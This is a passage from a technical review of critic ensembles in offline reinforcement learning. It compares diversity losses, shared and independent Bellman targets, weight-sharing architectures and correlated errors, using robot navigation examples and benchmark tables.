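Research on image classifiers gives another reason to doubt disagreement that comes from a loss term. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles with four different loss terms that encouraged or discouraged disagreement between members' predictions. Compared with ordinary training, encouraging disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. But it made 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks less accurate and made no significant difference to another 29%. On ImageNet, a large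 collection of labelled photographs, the strongest setting lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%.

To find out why, the team looked at the images that members of a diversified ensemble disagreed on most. An ordinary ensemble would have classified most of them correctly. Abe and colleagues point out that a loss term would have to detect errors perfectly to add disagreement only to wrong predictions. Large networks are usually confident and correct, so most of the added disagreement damages good predictions.

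The damage may not carry over to critics. A classifier outputs probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so if all members are already certain of the right answer, any disagreement makes the average worse. Q-values have no such limit, and one critic's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues found that large networks trained on a squared error, as critics are, could benefit from diversity. They also left out methods that, like EDAC, diversify gradients. But their point about detecting errors still applies to EDAC, because its loss term is the same whether the critics are right or wrong about nearby actions.

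Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, trained ensembles to minimize the squared error of their average prediction, which indirectly rewards disagreement. If two members both predict 10, one can move to 13 and the other to 7 without changing the average. On four regression datasets, such constant offsets accounted for about half of the apparent diversity. The members also came to depend on one another, so removing a few at random greatly increased the error.

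EDAC prevents this trick because each critic has to match the target by itself, and an offset would increase its squared error. Tilting adds less error, because three critics that have learned the same slope can tilt their surfaces in different directions around a recorded action without changing their predictions there. They then disagree more about nearby actions, although none of them has learned anything new.

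Results from reinforcement learning are more favorable. *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity* (2020) forced ensembles of two or three Q-networks to differ in their internal features. On simple games such as *Catcher*, the improvements were statistically significant in almost all the settings tested. By contrast, *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* found that members of a diverse ensemble can perform worse than an agent trained alone. It attributes the loss largely to each member having collected only a small share of its own training data. That explanation doesn't distinguish EDAC from its offline rivals, because neither EDAC nor the rivals collect any data.

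### Whether distance is enough

A penalty based on distance may be enough for a robot to act well. Suppose a recorded action is worth 8, and the critics predict 13 on average for an unfamiliar action that is really worth 2. A penalty of 6 lowers the estimate to 7, so the policy correctly keeps to the recorded action. The penalty is much smaller than the actual error of 11, but it only had to be larger than 5. If the unfamiliar action were worth 12, the same penalty would make the robot miss an improvement of 4, which is usually less serious than a fall.

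The locomotion scores support this view. *CORL* (2022), a library that reimplemented and reran the main offline algorithms, found EDAC the best on these tasks by a significant margin. In An and colleagues' runs, EDAC averaged 85.2, while BCQ and BEAR, two earlier methods that explicitly keep the policy close to the data, averaged 64.2 and 52.4. If EDAC does mostly penalize distance, it evidently does so more usefully than those methods, perhaps because a high enough predicted value can still outweigh the penalty.

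In the tests by *CORL*, however, neither SAC-N nor EDAC could solve AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, and both did poorly with the robotic hand. IQL was among the three strongest methods on average across all the tasks. The maze gives a reward only at the goal, so the failures there may be due more to rare rewards than to the penalty. A direct test would compare EDAC with an explicit distance penalty of the same strength, using the same critics and data.

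## How independence is lost: shared targets and shared weights

EDAC makes its critics slope in different directions, but like SAC-N it trains all of them on one target. Ghasemipour and colleagues argue that sharing a target undermines the ensemble. Under some conditions, a shared pessimistic target leads to higher value estimates than a target with no pessimism. Critics can also lose their independence by sharing weights, which saves a lot of computation.

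### One label for four critics

Suppose the warehouse robot's policy picks the untried right turn at the junction, for which the four critics predict 20, 14, 12 and 6. The log records a reward of 1 for driving forward in the corridor. To label this record, each critic can use its own prediction for the right turn (an independent target), or all four can use the lowest prediction (a shared target).

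| Critic | Independent target | Shared target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 13.6 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 11.8 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Disagreement after training | 4.5 | 0 |

With independent targets, driving forward has a lower confidence bound of 12.7 − 4.5 = 8.2. With the shared target, the bound is 6.4. Both are below the 10 for turning back, so a cautious robot turns back either way. But the shared target removes the disagreement that independent targets carry back from the junction and reflects the uncertainty only in a lower label, so someone who monitored only the disagreement would see no warning.

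When Ghasemipour and colleagues reviewed earlier ensemble methods, online and offline, they found that most used shared pessimistic targets.

### The neural tangent kernel

They used the neural tangent kernel (NTK) to work out what happens over many rounds of training. The NTK measures how much a training step on one input changes a network's prediction for another. Its value for two inputs is the dot product of the two predictions' gradients with respect to the weights. A step that raises one prediction also raises the other if this value is positive, and lowers it if the value is negative.

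In an ordinary network, the kernel changes during training and depends on the random starting weights. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, it stays fixed and is the same for every member, and a simple formula gives the predictions after training. Let x stand for the recorded state-action pairs and y for their labels. Let x′ stand for the next pairs, each of which combines a recorded next state with the action the policy picks there. A network that starts with the predictions Q⁰ ends with

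$$Q(x') = Q^0(x') + C\,\big(y - Q^0(x)\big), \qquad C = \Theta(x',x)\,\Theta(x,x)^{-1}$$

where Θ is the kernel. The entries of C are weights. If the weight between a record and a next pair is 0.5, raising the record's label by 1 raises the prediction for that next pair by 0.5.

Negative weights are common in extrapolation. For example, a straight line through two points at positions 0 and 1 can be extended to position 1.8. Raising the point at 0 by 1 lowers the line's height at 1.8 by 0.8, so that point's weight is −0.8.

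Members that train on the same labels differ only in

$$d = Q^0(x') - C\,Q^0(x)$$

This is the part of a member's random starting predictions that fitting the data does not remove. Its average over members is zero.

### Two orders of operation

Theorem 3.1 in the paper describes the estimates after many rounds of fitting. Each round carries values back by one step, with the discount factor γ and the weights in C, so the total effect is the matrix

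$$M = I + \gamma C + \gamma^2 C^2 + \dots$$

Suppose that the cautious estimate is the ensemble mean minus one standard deviation, and that the shared target uses the same rule. In the long run, both methods subtract a penalty from the same average, MCR, where R is the list of recorded rewards. Only the penalties differ:

$$\text{independent: } \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(M d)^2\big]} \qquad\qquad \text{shared: } M\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[d^2\big]}$$

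The squares and roots apply to each entry separately, and the expectation is over random starting weights. With independent targets, M carries each member's deviation back through time before the spread is calculated. With a shared target, the spread of d is calculated first, and M then carries it back.

The penalty from independent targets is a standard deviation, so it cannot be negative. The shared rule multiplies standard deviations by the entries of M, some of which may be negative. If the negative entries outweigh the positive ones, the penalty becomes negative and raises the value estimate.

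Neither penalty includes the rewards R. In this limit, disagreement depends on where the recorded pairs and the next pairs lie, not on how hard the labels are to predict. Prior functions and EDAC's loss term have a similar weakness.

The theorem assumes a fixed, deterministic policy, an environment without terminal states, and training that does not diverge (γ times the size of C is below 1).

### A penalty of −1.16

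Two next pairs, in states A and B, can be enough to produce a bonus. Let d have a standard deviation of 1 in A and 3 in B, and let the discount factor γ be 0.9. The record that leads to B has a weight of −0.8 on the prediction in A, and all other weights are zero, so M reduces to I + γC.

Under the shared rule, the label of the record that leads to B contains a penalty of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Because of the negative weight, lowering this label by 2.7 raises every member's prediction in A by 0.8 × 2.7 = 2.16. The final estimate in A subtracts the spread of 1 there. The total penalty is therefore 1 − 2.16 = −1.16, so the estimate that was meant to be cautious is 1.16 higher than a plain average with no penalty.

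With independent targets, the labels contain no penalty. A member whose prediction in B is 3 too high gets a label that is 2.7 too high, and its prediction in A falls by 2.16. If a member's prediction in B is 3 too low, its prediction in A rises by 2.16. These shifts push the members apart. If the deviations in A and B are uncorrelated, the penalty in A is √(1² + 2.16²), or about 2.4. Depending on the correlation, it could be between 1.16 and 3.16.

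Reversing the sign of the weight shows that the shared rule can also go wrong in the other direction:

| Weight | Penalty, shared target | Penalty, independent targets (uncorrelated) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −1.16 | 2.38 |
| 0.8 | 3.16 | 2.38 |

The bonus doubles to 2.32 if the designer is more cautious and subtracts two standard deviations instead of one, in both the labels and the final estimate.

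### Random problems and a gap in the data

Ghasemipour and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems to check that bonuses can occur. Each problem had 25 records, with random rewards and a discount factor of 0.5, and each state and each action was a list of 30 random numbers. The critics were linear models, for which the same formulas hold. After excluding problems in which training was liable to diverge, they found a bonus for at least one next pair in 221 of the runs. This result can't be used to estimate how common bonuses are in real tasks, because one affected pair out of 25 was enough to count and the next states were unrelated to the actions taken.

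Shared targets did better in a second test. The agent moves along a line from −1 to 1, always 0.1 to the right, toward a reward near the right end. The team deleted all records from the middle third of the line. The agent's value should be uncertain to the left of this gap, because its path leads through the gap, and nearly certain to the right. An ensemble of 64 small networks with independent targets reproduced this pattern. Shared targets gave a lower bound close to the one from independent targets, so the flaw in the formula does not show up in every problem.

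In the same test, the networks' predictions approached the theorem's formulas as the team widened them from 32 to 32,768 units, but the useful pattern of disagreement faded. This is probably because infinitely wide networks of this type learn no new features from the data. Even the widest networks kept the pattern when the team scaled the weights in a way that allows feature learning. The theorem therefore describes a limit in which an ensemble is less informative than the ensembles people use in practice.

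### MSG

Their own algorithm, MSG (Model Standard-deviation Gradients), takes the caution out of the targets. Each critic trains on its own label,

$$y_i = r + \gamma\, Q^-_i(s',a')$$

and only the policy step uses the disagreement. The policy moves toward actions with a high lower confidence bound, Q̄(s,a) − κσ(s,a), where κ is 4 or 8. These are large multiples, given that the minimum over 500 independent critics corresponds to about 3.

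The main test was AntMaze. The data consist of runs along arbitrary paths, so the robot must combine pieces of different runs to get from one corner of the maze to the opposite one. Here are the scores on the six AntMaze datasets:

| Maze and data | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 74.0 | 87.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| U-shaped, diverse | 84.0 | 62.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
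| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

MSG scored far higher than CQL and IQL in the large mazes. The comparison somewhat favours MSG, because its scores are for the best of up to eight settings on each dataset, while the CQL and IQL scores come from earlier papers. But the team also ran CQL with a similar number of settings, and it failed completely on the medium and large mazes.

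On RL Unplugged, a second collection of tasks, MSG matched or beat the best existing methods on every task except making a humanoid robot run. Its networks were about a sixtieth the size of theirs.

In the large mazes, performance rose clearly as the number of critics increased from 1 to 4, 16 and 64. Four critics already did quite well, but their results depended more on the other settings. On the D4RL locomotion tasks, increasing the number of critics from 4 to 64 made no noticeable difference. Ghasemipour and colleagues attribute this contrast to the data, which they consider close to imitation data on the locomotion tasks and more diverse in the mazes.

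Some strong offline methods still use small ensembles. FQL and ReBRAC each train two critics, and *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that both performed worse on a large ant maze when trained with only one. The paper's own method, ALBUM, uses a single critic, so an ensemble is not the only way to stabilize value learning.

### The shared variants in the mazes

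The most direct evidence for independent targets comes from two variants of MSG that differ from it by only two lines of code. One trains all critics on a shared lower confidence bound, and the other trains them on a shared minimum. Both failed completely on the AntMaze tasks, whether they used 4 critics or 64.

This result also bears on why SAC-N and EDAC failed on AntMaze in the tests by *CORL*. Rare rewards looked like a possible cause, but MSG learned from equally rare rewards. (It did rescale them, as is usual for this task, so that every step costs 2 until the robot reaches the goal and earns 2.)

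*Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness* (2023) attributes these failures to too much pessimism, so it uses independent targets in its own AntMaze experiments. The bonus in Theorem 3.1 may therefore not be the cause. The pessimism explanation also fits the theorem, because the shared rule overstates the penalty when the weights are positive, and the excess builds up over long paths.

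Suppose a path has 100 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a weight of 1 from each step to the one before, and that d has a standard deviation of 0.1 at every step and is uncorrelated between steps. The shared rule adds the standard deviations, which gives a penalty of 6.3 at the start of the path. With independent targets, the variances add instead, and the penalty is 0.66. If the designer subtracts four standard deviations at each step, the shared penalty grows to 25, which could easily hide a reward at the far end of the maze.

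Neither paper measured whether the estimates in the mazes were too high or too low, so the cause remains uncertain. The comparison does show that the choice of target alone can determine success or failure.

### Why MSG still needed a conservative term

Although MSG relies mainly on disagreement, Ghasemipour and colleagues added a term from CQL to each critic's loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q_i(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q_i(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

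As in CQL, this term applies whether or not the critics agree. The weight α sets its strength. The best setting used a positive α on five of the six AntMaze datasets with 64 critics, and on all six with 4 critics.

The team found that the CQL term can be necessary in two situations. One is when the data are narrow, such as records from only an expert. The range of values an ensemble predicts for an unfamiliar action comes only from its data, and expert data contain no examples of bad actions, so all the critics may extrapolate high values in a similar way. In the warehouse, a log in which every recorded action is worth about 8 could lead all four critics to predict about 8 for a right turn that is really worth 2. A penalty on disagreement would hardly lower that estimate, while the CQL term would lower it if the policy favored the right turn.

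The other situation is an environment where small deviations have large consequences. The Hopper and Walker2d robots can fall over after a slight change in torque, so staying near the recorded actions is safer. On these robots, CQL and another method that keeps the policy near the data were less sensitive to their settings than MSG.

Setting α too high also does harm. In the mazes, omitting the conservative term worked better than making it too strong, except with a single critic, where there is no disagreement to use.

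### The conflict with SAC-N

These results are hard to square with those of An and colleagues, whose SAC-N trains all critics on a shared minimum. On Hopper, adding critics turned a useless policy into one as good as the expert. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested their shared-minimum variant on 12 datasets, four for each of the same three robots. With 4 critics it did about as well as MSG, but with 64 its performance dropped significantly on 7 of the 12. MSG itself remained stable. (The paper is not entirely consistent here, since its appendix describes the shared-minimum variant as much worse than MSG and no better than a single critic.)

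One difference between the studies is the CQL term, which SAC-N lacks but the shared-minimum variant could use, as MSG did. When An and colleagues gave CQL 100 critics, its score on data from the mediocre policy fell on HalfCheetah (from 46.9 to 43.7) and Walker2d (from 79.5 to 71.3) as well as on Hopper. The shared-minimum variant may also have been made too cautious by combining the CQL term with a minimum over many critics. But if the search for its best setting included α = 0, which removes the CQL term, as the search for MSG did, this can explain at most part of the difference in results.

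The number of critics may explain more of the conflict. SAC-N's reported scores come from 10 critics on HalfCheetah and 20 on most Walker2d datasets, so they don't show how well 64 would work there. On Hopper, 64 may be too few, since 50 critics without diversification failed on both the mediocre and the expert data. A fixed ensemble of 64 could therefore be too cautious for one robot and not cautious enough for another, while SAC-N could use a suitable number for each.

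The theorem suggests another possible reason for the drop. In the infinitely wide limit, the members' predictions follow a Gaussian distribution, as the formula for SAC-N assumes. By that formula, the multiple of the disagreement that SAC-N subtracts grows from about 1.1 with 4 critics to 2.3 with 64. This more than doubles any distortion from the shared target, in either direction. With independent targets, the strength of the penalty does not depend on the number of critics, which would explain why MSG did not change.

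SAC-N and MSG differ in other details too. SAC-N's targets and policy step both include a reward for varied behavior, but MSG's formulas do not. MSG starts with 50,000 steps of imitation. Ghasemipour and colleagues ran each locomotion setting with two random seeds, while An and colleagues used four.

Neither team ran SAC-N with independent targets and everything else unchanged, which would settle the matter. An and colleagues measured the penalty in SAC-N as the ensemble mean minus the minimum, but that difference cannot be negative, whatever the shared target does to the mean. Detecting a bonus would require comparing the estimates with those of an ensemble trained without pessimism.

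The evidence so far favors independent targets in the mazes, while a shared minimum can work very well for locomotion if the designer chooses the number of critics for each task. Regardless of these scores, independent targets have an advantage when disagreement is used as a warning, because they preserve disagreement about actions whose consequences are unknown.

### Sharing weights to save time

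Sixty-four separate critics are expensive. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore tried MSG with three cheaper architectures that researchers had developed for supervised learning.

A multi-head ensemble modifies only the last layer of a single network, as REM does. A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network also modifies the first layer. It receives N copies of the input side by side and outputs N predictions, so each member can in principle use its own path through the shared layers in between. In a batch ensemble, the members share one weight matrix in every layer, and each member rescales the layer's inputs and outputs with its own two vectors.

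The table gives training speeds relative to a single critic with the CQL term. CQL itself ran at 0.27.

| Architecture | 4 members | 64 members |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Multi-head | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| MIMO | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Batch ensemble | 0.72 | 0.29 |

With 64 members, the multi-head ensemble trained eight times as fast as separate networks. Batch ensembles mostly save memory, because the policy step still has to evaluate every member separately.

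On the locomotion tasks, the ensembles that need less compute were competitive with established methods, and batch ensembles did best among them. In the ant mazes, all three failed with most settings, whether they had 4 members or 64. These ensembles were tested with two random seeds, compared with five for separate networks, but the gap in performance was wide.

The experiment does not identify the reason, but one obvious weakness of a multi-head ensemble is that its heads can disagree only about differences that the shared layers pass on to them. Suppose the shared layers give almost the same output for the left and right turns, because training on the log never required the network to distinguish the right turn from anything. Every head has learned to predict 5 for the left turn, so it also predicts about 5 for the right turn, which is really worth 2. The heads barely disagree, but they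 are all wrong by about 3. Neither independent targets nor more heads can prevent this. Separate networks would each have developed their own features, and some would probably have treated the two turns differently.

### The rank-one design

Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to combine low cost with good uncertainty estimates. Despite its name, their network uses the same kind of layer as a batch ensemble. Member k has the weight matrix

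$$W_k = W \circ (v_k s_k^\top)$$

where W is the shared matrix, vₖ and sₖ are the member's own vectors, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. The product of the two vectors is a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same row.

For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W has 65,536 entries, and each member adds only 512. Ten members need 70,656 weights in this layer, compared with 655,360 for ten separate networks. To make the members differ at the start, the vectors contain random signs. For example, two members might begin with

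$$W=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\-1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\1&-3\end{pmatrix}$$

The two matrices give different outputs, but they are not independent. If training on member 1's error raises the top left entry of W from 4 to 5, that entry also becomes 5 for member 2.

The ensemble members also share a target, which is the minimum of their value estimates, as in SAC-N. The policy step adds a reward for giving recorded actions a high probability, and this reward mattered most on expert data.

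On 15 locomotion tasks, the rank-one design averaged 83.6, ahead of an earlier ensemble method, PBRL, with 74.4, and EDAC with 71.2. But this version of EDAC had only 10 critics, even on Hopper, where An and colleagues had used 50. Their EDAC scores on the same 15 tasks average 82.9, so the rank-one design roughly matches EDAC. It took 17.8 seconds per 1,000 training steps, compared with 103 for PBRL and 32.4 for CQL.

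Nguyen and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates directly by fitting the network to a wavy one-dimensional curve between −7 and 7 and plotting its predictions from −10 to 10. The members' disagreement grew gradually outside the training range. This is an easy case, with fixed labels and a single input, and the team did not compare the disagreement with a critic's errors.

A test that varied the number of members raises more doubt. It used the Walker2d data that mix mediocre and expert policies:

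| Members | Normalized return | Average predicted value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 5 | 92.9 | 410 |
| 10 | 112.8 | 373 |
| 15 | 23 | −5 × 10⁶ |
| 20 | 0.4 | −2 × 10¹² |

Nguyen and colleagues take this to confirm that the number of members controls how pessimistic the method is. That explains the direction of the change but hardly its size. In SAC-N's formula, going from 10 critics to 20 raises the multiple of the disagreement only from 1.56 to 1.88. That cannot by itself turn 373 into minus two trillion, so training must have diverged.

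SAC-N reached 116.7 on the same dataset with 20 separate critics, so a shared minimum over 20 members does not have to produce this result. The shared matrix is a plausible cause. When a low target pulls one member's predictions down, the change in W can lower the others' too, which lowers the next minimum and hence the next target. But the two methods differ in other respects, and Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the test with separate networks. They also tested the design only on locomotion tasks, where batch ensembles had already done well, and not in the mazes where they had failed.

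## Errors that every member makes

Separate networks and independent targets keep one critic's errors from spreading to the others, but the critics can still separately learn the same wrong value. A short calculation shows how much of the critics' error their disagreement can reveal.

### An error in two parts

Let Q be the true value of an action, Qᵢ the prediction of critic i, and Q̄ the ensemble mean. Each critic's error has two parts, the distance from the truth to the mean and the distance from the mean to the critic:

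$$Q_i - Q = (\bar Q - Q) + (Q_i - \bar Q)$$

Square both sides and average over the N critics. The cross term contains the average of Qᵢ − Q̄, which is zero because deviations from a mean cancel. This leaves

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Q_i-Q)^2 = (\bar Q-Q)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Q_i-\bar Q)^2$$

The members' mean squared error is therefore the squared error of the ensemble mean plus the disagreement. Here are two ensembles that estimate an action with a true value of 10:

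| Predictions | Ensemble mean | Squared error of the mean | Disagreement (variance) | Members' mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48, 50, 52 | 50 | 1,600 | 2.7 | 1,602.7 |
| 4, 10, 16 | 10 | 0 | 24 | 24 |

The squared error of the mean cannot be negative, so the members' mean squared error is at least as large as the disagreement. With a variance of 24, the critics' root-mean-square error is at least 4.9 (the square root of 24), whatever the true value is. Their mean can still be exactly right, as it is in this case. With a variance of 2.7, the root-mean-square error is at least 1.6, but low disagreement puts no upper limit on it, and in the first row it is about 40.

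A penalty on disagreement handles both ensembles badly. Taking the minimum lowers the first estimate from 50 to 48, which removes only 2 of the 40 points of error. It also lowers the second estimate, which was correct, from 10 to 4. To bring the first estimate down to 10, a lower confidence bound would have to subtract more than 24 standard deviations, while MSG subtracts 4 or 8.

Predictions of 48, 50 and 52 would be excellent if the true value were 50, but members that all share a large error could produce the same predictions. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no calculation on the predictions alone can distinguish these two cases, because raising the true value by some amount and lowering every member's error by the same amount leaves all the predictions unchanged. Only outside evidence, such as the return that the agent collects, can distinguish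 them.

A single return is a noisy measurement of the true value, so subtracting it from every critic's prediction adds the same noise to every critic's apparent error. This noise looks exactly like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab address this by using two references with independent noise. For a critic, one could run the policy twice from the same state and action, subtract each return from the ensemble mean, and multiply the two differences. Over many such pairs, the noise averages out of the product, leaving the squared error of the ensemble mean.

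### What more members cannot buy

Suppose that each critic's error averages zero over many state-action pairs and has a variance of σₑ². (The subscript distinguishes it from the disagreement, σ².) Any two critics' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average adds up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσₑ² each, and divides the total by N²:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Q - Q) = \sigma_e^2\left(\frac{1}{N}+\frac{N-1}{N}\,\rho\right)$$

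By the identity, the expected disagreement is the rest of σₑ²:

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = \sigma_e^2\,(1-\rho)\,\frac{N-1}{N}$$

As N grows, the variance of the mean's error approaches ρσₑ², and the disagreement approaches (1 − ρ)σₑ². Take critics that are typically off by 10, so σₑ² is 100, with a correlation of 0.75:

| Critics | Variance of the mean's error | Typical error of the mean | Expected disagreement (variance) |
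|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 81.3 | 9.0 | 18.8 |
| 10 | 77.5 | 8.8 | 22.5 |
| 500 | 75.1 | 8.7 | 24.9 |

Going from 4 critics to 500 reduces the typical error of the mean by only 0.3. The mean of N critics whose errors have correlation ρ is as accurate as the mean of N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent critics, which is 1.33 for the ensemble of 500. Adding members makes the measured disagreement steadier, but it settles at 25, while the mean's squared error averages 75.

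If their errors were uncorrelated, 500 equally accurate critics would have a disagreement of 99.8, and the variance of their mean's error would be 0.2. So if two ensembles have equally accurate members, the one whose members disagree more has the more accurate mean. Warnings based on disagreement rely on the opposite relationship, although they compare different actions within a single ensemble.

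Real critics can be worse than the table suggests, because their errors on the actions a policy prefers do not average to zero. An overestimate shared equally by every member adds to the error of the mean but leaves the disagreement unchanged.

### Where shared errors come from

Critics with the same architecture tend to extrapolate in the same way. For very wide networks trained on fixed labels, a formula makes this precise. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, start from this result of neural tangent kernel theory. Let X be the training inputs, y their labels and x a new input. As before, C holds the weight of each label in the prediction, and κ describes how the networks' random starting predictions vary together. After training, the ensemble has

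$$\text{mean} = C\,y, \qquad \text{variance} = \kappa(x,x) - 2\,C\,\kappa(X,x) + C\,\kappa(X,X)\,C^\top$$

The architecture and the inputs determine both C and κ. The labels y appear in the mean but not in the variance.

For example, suppose the training inputs are at positions 0 and 1, and the networks on average extrapolate along a straight line to position 3. The weights are then −2 and 3. For simplicity, let the starting predictions at the three positions be independent with a variance of 1. The variance at position 3 is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, so the standard deviation is about 3.7. The true value there is 10.

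| Labels at 0 and 1 | Ensemble mean at 3 | Error of the mean | Disagreement (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10 | 14 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 8, 20 | 44 | 34 | 3.7 |

Steeper labels raise every member's line. The error grows from 4 to 34, but the disagreement stays the same because it depends only on the positions.

Zanger and colleagues prove that the same holds for critics that learn the values of a given policy from their own Bellman targets, which agrees with Ghasemipour and colleagues' theorem. Rewards can still affect the variance indirectly by changing the policy and therefore the actions in the targets. Both results apply to infinitely wide networks, and the labels can influence disagreement in finite networks.

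Disagreement that does not depend on the labels can still be useful when missing data are the main problem. Zanger and colleagues tested this in a grid world where an agent had to reach a door of a given color. The training data came from a policy that systematically failed on some combinations of task and layout. Before each episode, the agent could refuse some of the tasks. On the largest grids, an ensemble of 35 members with random priors, which refused the tasks it was most uncertain about, earned 6.5 on average, compared with 3.4 for a single DQN that refused tasks at random.

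The second source of shared error is the data. Suppose that in the warehouse log, wide exits always led somewhere valuable and narrow ones did not. The untried right exit is wide but leads to a dead end. Even critics that share no weights or targets can all learn that wide exits are good, because this rule fits every record. Resampling does not help, since no resample contains a wide exit with a low reward.

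Incorrect reward labels cause shared errors even where data are plentiful. If a faulty counter records every delivery twice, going straight appears to be worth 16 instead of 8. All the critics learn 16, and more records only make them agree more closely. Bad luck can have a similar effect in a small dataset. If going straight is equally likely to yield 16 or 0, and the log contains two rewards of 16 and one of 0, critics trained on all three records agree on 10.7 instead of 8. Training each critic on a different resample of the records would reveal this uncertainty, but it would not reveal the faulty counter.

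Bellman targets carry a shared error back to earlier states, even if each critic has its own target. Suppose three critics predict 48, 50 and 52 for an action whose true value is 10, and the step before it earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, their own targets for that earlier step are 44.2, 46 and 47.8, while the correct value is also 10. All three critics learn values that are about 36 too high, and they still barely disagree.

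### Why the policy finds these actions

A policy that maximizes a cautious estimate avoids actions the critics disagree about. Among the remaining actions, it favors those with the highest predictions, including any that all the critics overrate. The robot's choice between a recorded exit and three untried ones illustrates this, with a penalty of two standard deviations:

| Exit | True value | Ensemble mean | Disagreement (standard deviation) | Cautious estimate |
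|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (recorded) | 8 | 8 | 0.1 | 7.8 |
| Untried A | 2 | 13 | 5 | 3 |
| Untried B | 2 | 13 | 1 | 11 |
| Untried C | 12 | 12 | 3 | 6 |

The penalty correctly rules out A, but it also rules out C, the best exit, and the robot takes B, which is worth 2. A and B have the same average error, but only A's critics disagree enough to lower its score.

The problem gets worse as the policy searches through more actions. Afrin and Shihab analyze a simple search that draws K candidates and keeps the one with the highest ensemble mean. Let zₖ be the mean's error on candidate k, with an average of zero and a variance of v, and suppose that large errors are no more common than under a Gaussian distribution. For any positive λ,

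$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k z_k\right] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda z_k}\right] \le \frac{\log K}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

Choosing λ = √(2 log K/v) makes the right-hand side as small as possible, which gives a bound of √(2v log K). The selected candidate's error cannot exceed the largest error among the candidates, so the same bound limits how much the ensemble overrates its choice on average. For 100 critics with σₑ² = 100, the bound is:

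| Candidates searched | Uncorrelated errors | Correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 18.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 32.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 45.6 |

These are upper limits and can be loose. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates, and the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound.

The analysis covers the plain mean and does not fully apply to actor-critic training. It applies to a search that reacts to earlier scores only if the errors stay equally well behaved throughout the search. This condition may fail in actor-critic training because the actor and critics keep changing in response to each other. The direction of the effect is still the same, since training pushes the actor toward whatever the critics jointly overrate.

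### Does low variance mean familiar conditions?

Domain randomization trains a robot in many versions of a simulator, with different masses or floor friction, in the hope that reality will resemble one of them. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) describe a method, UARL, that uses agreement within an ensemble of critics to decide when the range of versions is wide enough.

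UARL trains the critics normally on data from the current range. On data from a slightly wider range, it adds a loss term that pushes each critic away from its own Bellman target, which is meant to make the critics disagree there. UARL then computes the variance of the critics' estimates on a small dataset from the target environment. If the variance is low, UARL treats the target conditions as familiar and the policy as ready to deploy. Otherwise, it widens the range and trains again.

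Danesh and colleagues derive the same error identity in their appendix and correctly conclude that high variance means high error. But the identity does not justify treating low variance as a sign of safety, as they partly concede. They write that low variance is not sufficient evidence unless the randomization covers every relevant condition, because critics may agree by coincidence. They also note that one of their assumptions can fail if all the critics converge to the same biased estimate.

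More fundamentally, the critics receive only the state and the action as inputs, not the robot's mass or the friction. Suppose a heavy load doubles the warehouse robot's braking distance. The state and the action at the junction are unchanged, so the four critics still predict 8.1, 7.9, 8.0 and 8.0 for going straight. Their disagreement is still 0.07, although the robot now crashes and the true value has fallen to 2. The disagreement can rise only if the load leads the robot to states or actions that were rare or absent in the critics' training data.

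Danesh and colleagues also offer a proof that any change in the physical parameters changes the true values by at least a certain amount, which will then show up in the variance. However, they use an upper limit on the effect of a change as a lower limit. Repainting the robot is a counterexample, because the paper lists color as a parameter and a new color need not change any value. Even a large change in the true values need not make the critics disagree, as the braking example shows.

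The experiments are more encouraging. In tests that varied the mass of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, UARL's variance separated familiar from unfamiliar conditions more consistently than that of EDAC and several other methods. Over three rounds of training, the variance on data from the target environment fell as the policy's return there rose. But training on an increasingly wide range of conditions could produce both trends by itself, so they do not show that low variance can distinguish a good policy from a bad one.

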